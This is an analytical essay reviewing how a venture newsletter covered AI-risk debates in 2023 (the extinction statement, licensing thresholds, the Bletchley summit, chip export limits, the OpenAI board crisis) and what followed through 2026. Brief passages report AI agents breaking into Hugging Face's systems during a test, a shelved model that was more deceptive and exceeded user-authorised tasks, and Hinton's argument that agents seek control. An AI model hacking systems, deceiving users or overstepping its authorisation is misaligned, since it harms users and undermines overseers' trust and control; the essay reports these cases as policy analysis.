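The reply is mostly about tone. Benaich conceded the imbalance, which was Hogarth's main evidence, but offered no way to correct it and did not discuss the hearings or the international agency. Benaich's only example of unproductive politics was that European lawmakers were distinguishing between foundation models and general-purpose AI, which Benaich thought meaningless. The distinction may have been meaningless, but apocalyptic essays did not cause it. Hogarth's language also did not put off the British government, which within months chose Hogarth to run a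 taskforce.

The two disagreed about how likely catastrophe was, and Benaich gave no reasons for thinking it unlikely. Financial interest does not explain the disagreement, since both were investors in AI start-ups. They had also written the 2022 report together, including its warning that capabilities were advancing faster than safety.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the risk of human extinction from AI treated as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined this time by Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with him and Yann LeCun. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, although the pause proposed in the earlier letter would have stopped their companies' most ambitious work.

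In the June issue, Air Street Press mistakenly attributed the statement to "(UC Berkeley's) Center for AI Safety". The center is an independent non-profit in San Francisco. The confusion is understandable because its director, Dan Hendrycks, has a Berkeley doctorate, and the university has a Center for Human-Compatible AI whose executive director signed the pause letter.

Benaich and Sebbouh thought the statement "so vague that it's difficult to judge". They were willing to make extinction risk a global priority but wanted to know what anyone was supposed to do about it. They told the scientists who had signed to prepare for their television appearances or cancel them, because "botched TV interviews" were damaging the scientists' cause. They did not say which interviews or what had gone wrong. They recommended an interview with Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, which they considered a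 measured contribution to "a debate of faith".

The center deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. In a short introduction, it explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many of them shared that concern. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. People who agree about a danger often disagree about the remedy, as the pause letter had shown. Within days of its release, the Future of Life Institute was explaining why some signatories had hedged. The one-sentence statement allowed people who disagreed about remedies to sign together.

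The comparison with nuclear war also hinted at international agreement as a remedy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*, from earlier in May, reports Hinton's view that the United States and China might reach an agreement on existential risk, as they could over nuclear weapons, because all countries are "in the same boat."

Benaich and Sebbouh were right that nobody could judge the statement as a policy, but it was definite enough for Ng to disagree with. In The Batch's *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI*, Ng wrote that he could not see how AI posed "any meaningful risk" of extinction and expected it to do far more good than harm. He cited the linguist Emily Bender, who called such warnings a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared them with earlier panics about new technology.

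These objections are about motives and precedents, and do not address Hinton's reasoning, which was that people will build AI agents that set their own subgoals, and that gaining control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. Ng seems to have recognised this, and promised to talk to people who could explain how extinction might happen.

The suspicion about motives applies more strongly to the company heads than to professors like Hinton and Bengio. A laboratory could sign the statement in May without changing anything it did afterwards.

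### Licences and the problem of measurement

Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had made a more concrete proposal to Congress. According to Air Street Press, he suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Critics called this vague and self-serving, since OpenAI could meet licensing requirements more easily than a new competitor. Benaich and Sebbouh thought the criticism "at least partially deserved", but added that if AI was as dangerous as some experts claimed, requiring a licence to build it "isn't such a bad idea". They took this view even though their firm had holdings in model builders such as Adept and Poolside.

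They doubted whether AI was that dangerous. They also questioned the threshold, because nobody had reliable, cheap ways to evaluate models and researchers had not agreed on which capabilities to measure, "never mind choosing the right threshold".

Benaich and Sebbouh drew support from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. Under the paper's framework, evaluators test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or mounting cyberattacks, and whether it is inclined to use them. Benaich and Sebbouh concluded that this would be very difficult and that even a full set of tests would miss some dangers. If a model doesn't show a capability in a test, it may lack that capability, or the evaluators may not have found the prompt that brings it out. Without accepted tests, they wrote, the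 debate was stuck between people who wanted to stop everything and people who wanted to race ahead.

This was the newsletter's best contribution to the argument that spring, but it was incomplete, because a regulator could have required licences for training runs above a set quantity of computation, as the Future of Life Institute had already suggested for the pause. Computation is easy to define, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year as data and designs improved. Patel and Han's estimates, multiplied together, imply that such improvements made the same computing power about 44 times as effective in six years, at least for small models.

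The charge of self-interest has lasted longer than Altman's proposal. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), the investor David Sacks accuses Anthropic's chief executive of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences.) Amodei answers that the rules Anthropic supports often exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Such exemptions would meet much of the 2023 objection if the thresholds are sensible.

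### When the laboratories did slow down

No laboratory paused in 2023 in response to the letter. OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 that summer, but its reasons were technical. For three years, the critics who had called a pause unrealistic seemed to be right.

The first real pauses came in the summer of 2026, after AI agents attacked real computer systems. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks when its models, during an internal test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to early evidence that an unreleased model might have reached the company's "critical" level of cyberattack ability. Kahn reports that some of OpenAI's largest runs were still on hold in mid-August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports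 that Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an accident, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if necessary. The chief executive's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps towards them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the delay.

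This is a long way from what the signatories requested in 2023.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Anthropic's delay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All laboratories | Anthropic |
| What stops | Training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Pretraining of one model; other research continues |
| Minimum length | Six months | Six weeks |
| Proof | Public and verifiable | The company's announcement; outside evaluators have begun working inside the company |
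| If companies refuse | Government moratorium | No penalty, since the delay is voluntary |
| Purpose | Shared safety rules with outside audits | Anthropic's own security and alignment |

The second row matters most. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during it. Lifland suspects the model slightly understates the effect. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later training stages anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked in September whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the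 race it proposed to slow.

A company can delay its own work only for as long as it can accept the resulting losses. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-month pause by American companies alone would use up at least half of such a lead, and a six-week pause roughly an eighth to a quarter. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason.

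Laboratories have now stopped large training runs without an accident to force them, which refutes the version of the objection that said they could not. But Ng claimed that nobody could stop every team without governments, and a company delaying its own work does not test that claim. Anthropic has moved towards the signatories' conditions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company thinks a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

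In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a different criticism of the 2023 letter, that the pause would have been wasted, and asks "what would you do with the extra time?" Amodei argues that the models of 2023 could not deceive or act coherently enough to teach researchers much about alignment, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is plausible for alignment experiments but less convincing for audits, tests and the tracking of computing power, which the signatories also wanted and which take years to set up. Benaich and Sebbouh complained in June 2023 that nobody could measure the capabilities on which a licence would depend, and six months of work on that problem would not have been wasted.

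## The Bletchley summit and the OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

### Britain changes its tone

The warnings of spring 2023 changed British policy faster than they changed what the laboratories did. In March the government had published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Benaich and Sebbouh described it fairly neutrally in Air Street Capital's issue of 2 April. They thought that governments could already regulate uses of AI in areas such as health and defence, but that experts had little idea how to regulate language model research, short of halting it. Their sympathies were clearer in an item on Italy's new ban on ChatGPT over privacy, which they called a "sad example" of Europe leading through regulation instead of innovation.

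The government then announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" and encourage adoption. Benaich wrote in Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter* (2023) of 21 May that he was "not exactly sure" what would come of it. He guessed it might look into licensing data, for example by letting AI companies pay to train on the BBC's archives.

It became a safety body instead. In June the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that the government's tone was growing more cautious. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was talking about "guardrails" and wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Ministers reportedly favoured a London watchdog similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

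Benaich and Sebbouh were sceptical in the June issue from Air Street Press. They found it surreal that a minister had written to *The Economist* to complain about the description "light-touch", which the government had used a year earlier. They asked who would run the new watchdog, who would pay for it, and whether a body in London could "command the global respect it would need to be effective". The last question was fair, since most of the companies the watchdog would oversee were American.

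By July, Benaich, Sebbouh and Chalmers were more positive. In that month's issue from Air Street Press, they described a "welcome, if overdue" shake-up in which Hogarth would run the taskforce and the government would probably phase out its AI Council, which they thought had too many industry grandees and too little knowledge of frontier research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* compares the new body to the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, which could act without the usual delays.

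The three authors also approved of a promise by DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give Britain early access to their models for safety research. They were less impressed by a £21 million fund for AI in hospitals, because start-ups would still have to sell their products to one hospital trust at a time. Sunak had announced the summit for "like-minded" nations, a phrase they explained as "(read: not Russia or China)".

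### What the summit agreed

China attended the summit. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. In the 5 November issue (Air Street Press, 2023), Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau put the number of countries at 27, perhaps because they left out the host. They did not mention China's attendance, which contradicted a statement in the newsletter in July.

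The July guess was right about part of the summit, though. On the second day, a smaller group discussed how to test new models. The British government had invited China to agree that frontier AI was risky, but did not invite it to this discussion. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, but not China. Rappler reports that Sunak called the group "like-minded".

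The Bletchley Declaration stated that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It mentioned "unintended issues of control" but not extinction, although the statement of 30 May had put that word in the headlines. Its agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ from country to country. It set no rules, deadlines or penalties, and the only date it gave was 2024, when the signatories promised to meet again.

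The newsletter's summary is broadly accurate in describing a "shared agenda" with future meetings in France and South Korea, though the hosts come from a separate announcement. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea would hold the next summit within six months and France another about a year later. Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau left out a more useful result, recorded in the UK government's *State of the Science* statement (2023). The countries agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which Britain commissioned from Bengio. Bengio's report became the International AI Safety Report, with full editions in 2025 and 2026.

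The three authors concluded that the summit had "defied expectations". They wrote that much of Britain's political media had been looking forward to an embarrassment but had instead seen "a powerful sign of the UK's convening power". This judgement is fair as far as attendance goes. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats China's inclusion as a success.

But the ability to bring people together is a modest test of success. Three weeks earlier, the State of AI Report had predicted limited progress on global governance in the coming year beyond high-level voluntary commitments, and the 2024 edition marked this prediction as correct. The Bletchley agreements fit it well, since even the one on testing was non-binding, as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted.

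British critics disagreed about what was missing. In September the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) had argued that the country's claim to leadership depended on "getting the domestic regime right". The newsletter cited a report by the think tank Onward, the Tony Blair Institute and the lobby group Startup Coalition, in which founders of young companies complained that the focus on safety was distracting the government from putting AI to use. Benaich and colleagues did not say whether they agreed. Britain had not imposed any new legal duties on the founders at that point, so they could complain only about the government's attention.

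### The institute and its access to models

The summit's most substantial result was the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce. Its first task was to prepare to test the models due in 2024. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with writing testing software that other national institutes now use. The paper counts similar bodies in ten other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to expand the institute's role, so they are inclined to judge it favourably, but its published work supports their account.

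The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In June 2023 Benaich and Sebbouh had complained that nobody could reliably measure such capabilities.

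The UK renamed the institute in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), explained that "security" better described the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The headline overstates the change, because the institute continued to work on the dangers that had most worried the Bletchley signatories.

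Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. This has been its greatest weakness since its founding. In September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The Trump administration dropped the request 17 days later (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). So the newsletter's question of June 2023 has a mixed answer. A London body did win the companies' respect, but a request from Washington could still cut off its access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's warning about domestic law now looks more justified than the founders' complaint, although a British law would not have prevented the White House's request.

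Later summits moved away from safety. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was an "AI Action Summit", and both the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. India held an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026.

Britain has since returned to the original subject. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a deal on AI in 2027. The article also cites the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

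### Chips, training runs and the trouble with limits

The November issue also contains a general argument against performance thresholds, based on American attempts to keep advanced chips out of China.

From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to sell China any AI chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA left the processors of its A100 and H100 chips unchanged, slowed their connections to other chips and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800.

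| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB per second) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

NVIDIA had good reason to go to this trouble. According to the July issue, China had historically provided 20 to 25% of its data centre revenue, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had ordered more than $1 billion worth of its chips. In October 2023 the US government stopped using connection speed as a test. It kept the limit of 4,800 on the processing score and added lower bands, starting at 1,600 and 2,400, for chips with a high "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area. It gave companies 30 days' notice, then told NVIDIA to halt shipments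 at once.

NVIDIA responded by designing the H20, which scored just below 2,400 and had too low a density to fall in the band that started at 1,600. In the December issue, Air Street Capital quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's warning that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau concluded that thresholds "of any kind" were dangerous, "whether for chips or LLM training", because the market would adapt and regulators would always be catching up. Later events supported them on chips, as DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough at the start of 2025, on 2,048 H800s.

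The three authors were less consistent about whether the controls worked. In the same passage they saw "clear signs that the current regime was effective", citing a Chinese memory chip maker that had needed to raise billions. But that company struggled mainly to get manufacturing equipment, which the United States restricted separately, so its troubles were not evidence that the limits on AI chips worked.

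The argument is weaker for training runs. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A chip maker gained billions in sales by staying under the export limit, whereas a developer would have to train a smaller model to stay under Biden's limit, and would avoid only paperwork. The order also allowed the commerce department to update the limit without waiting for Congress.

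Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a fuller case for such thresholds in 2024. They argued that training computation is easy to estimate in advance, that outsiders can check it, and that a high threshold exempts almost all small companies. They recommended using it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. This answers much of the newsletter's objection, but it doesn't solve the problem of models that become more capable without more training computation. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 showed how large that problem could be about a year after the summit.

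President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when few if any models had passed the American limit of 10²⁶ operations, so nobody found out how developers would have adapted to it. California used the same number in its frontier AI law of September 2025.

The European Union adopted a threshold too, after a long dispute over foundation models. In July 2023 the newsletter reported that 150 companies, including Siemens and Renault, had warned that the draft AI Act would make compliance prohibitively expensive. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed dropping the rules for foundation models. Benaich and Chalmers wrote in December that "cynics" had noticed that France had Mistral and Germany had another model builder, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who now advised Mistral, argued publicly with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Mistral failed to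 get the rules removed, and the compromise that negotiators reached on 8 December imposed some transparency duties on all such models and stricter rules on the most powerful. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI had an unusual legal structure in 2023. A non-profit, whose stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to that company but had no vote on the non-profit's board.

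On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as board chairman and resigned the same day. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire both men. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, signed it too, although he had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat.

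Benaich and Chalmers discussed the crisis in the 10 December issue and admitted they had "no insight into what really took place". They noted that many people on social media blamed effective altruists, whose movement takes extinction risk seriously and had ties to some of the directors, but they themselves thought the crisis had "far more to do with the laws of corporate gravity than existential risk".

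Benaich and Chalmers gave two reasons. The first was that OpenAI had tried to use "legal engineering" to hold together people with different objectives, but "legalese can only paper over the cracks for so long" when founders fundamentally disagree. The second was that Microsoft had defeated the board, even though safety advocates had won much of the public argument in 2023. Benaich and Chalmers thought it naive to believe that companies would pay for "efforts to sabotage their bottom line".

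### Corporate gravity, tested

Later evidence supports them on extinction risk. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the review, but not the full report, in March 2024. The firm found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

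The former directors also describe a loss of trust. Helen Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Sutskever, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2025, said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. These accounts do touch on safety, since Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

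But these accounts do not fit the claim about founders very well. Sutskever was the only founder among the four directors who removed Altman, and their complaint was more about Altman's honesty than about OpenAI's purpose. The legal structure also worked as intended. It gave a board with no financial interest the power to dismiss the chief executive, and the board used it, but the directors had no way to make the staff stay.

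The staff letter is the best evidence for corporate gravity. Employees were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and a collapse would have cost many of them a fortune. But their motives were probably mixed. The directors refused to explain themselves in detail, so even employees who did not care about the money had little reason to side with them. The board might still have lost if it had published its evidence on the first day, but the crisis does not prove that it would have.

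Calling the outcome "Microsoft's defeat of the board" also gives one company too much credit, although the employees' threat to leave would have been much weaker without Microsoft's job offers. Competition authorities soon took an interest in Microsoft's influence. In December 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, and in January 2024 America's Federal Trade Commission began a study of several such deals.

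The State of AI Report had predicted in October that one of these two bodies would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and the 2024 edition marked the prediction as correct. That was a little generous, because the British authority never opened a formal merger investigation and the American study ended in a report. The British authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

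Benaich and Chalmers called OpenAI's structure "unsustainable". In December 2024 the company proposed to end the non-profit's control, but it abandoned that proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the restructuring completed that October, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of an ordinary share-issuing company and appoints its directors. Microsoft owns about 27%. The cap on investors' profits has gone, as the theory of corporate gravity would predict, but the non-profit keeps control because the two attorneys general had the legal power to insist on it.

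The claim that companies will not sacrifice profit for safety faced a direct test in September 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

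The strict version of the claim is wrong, because OpenAI gave up revenue by doing this in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks. A weaker version still holds, because OpenAI limited the loss to weeks by releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision may also have protected profits in the longer run, since customers do not want to buy an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

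Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had already argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that the crisis showed self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments should therefore regulate AI companies. Benaich and Chalmers had described the same pressure five months earlier, but used it to criticise safety advocates for being naive about companies. If they were right, that pressure is also a reason for outside rules, including the kind of reporting requirement the newsletter had criticised in November 2023.
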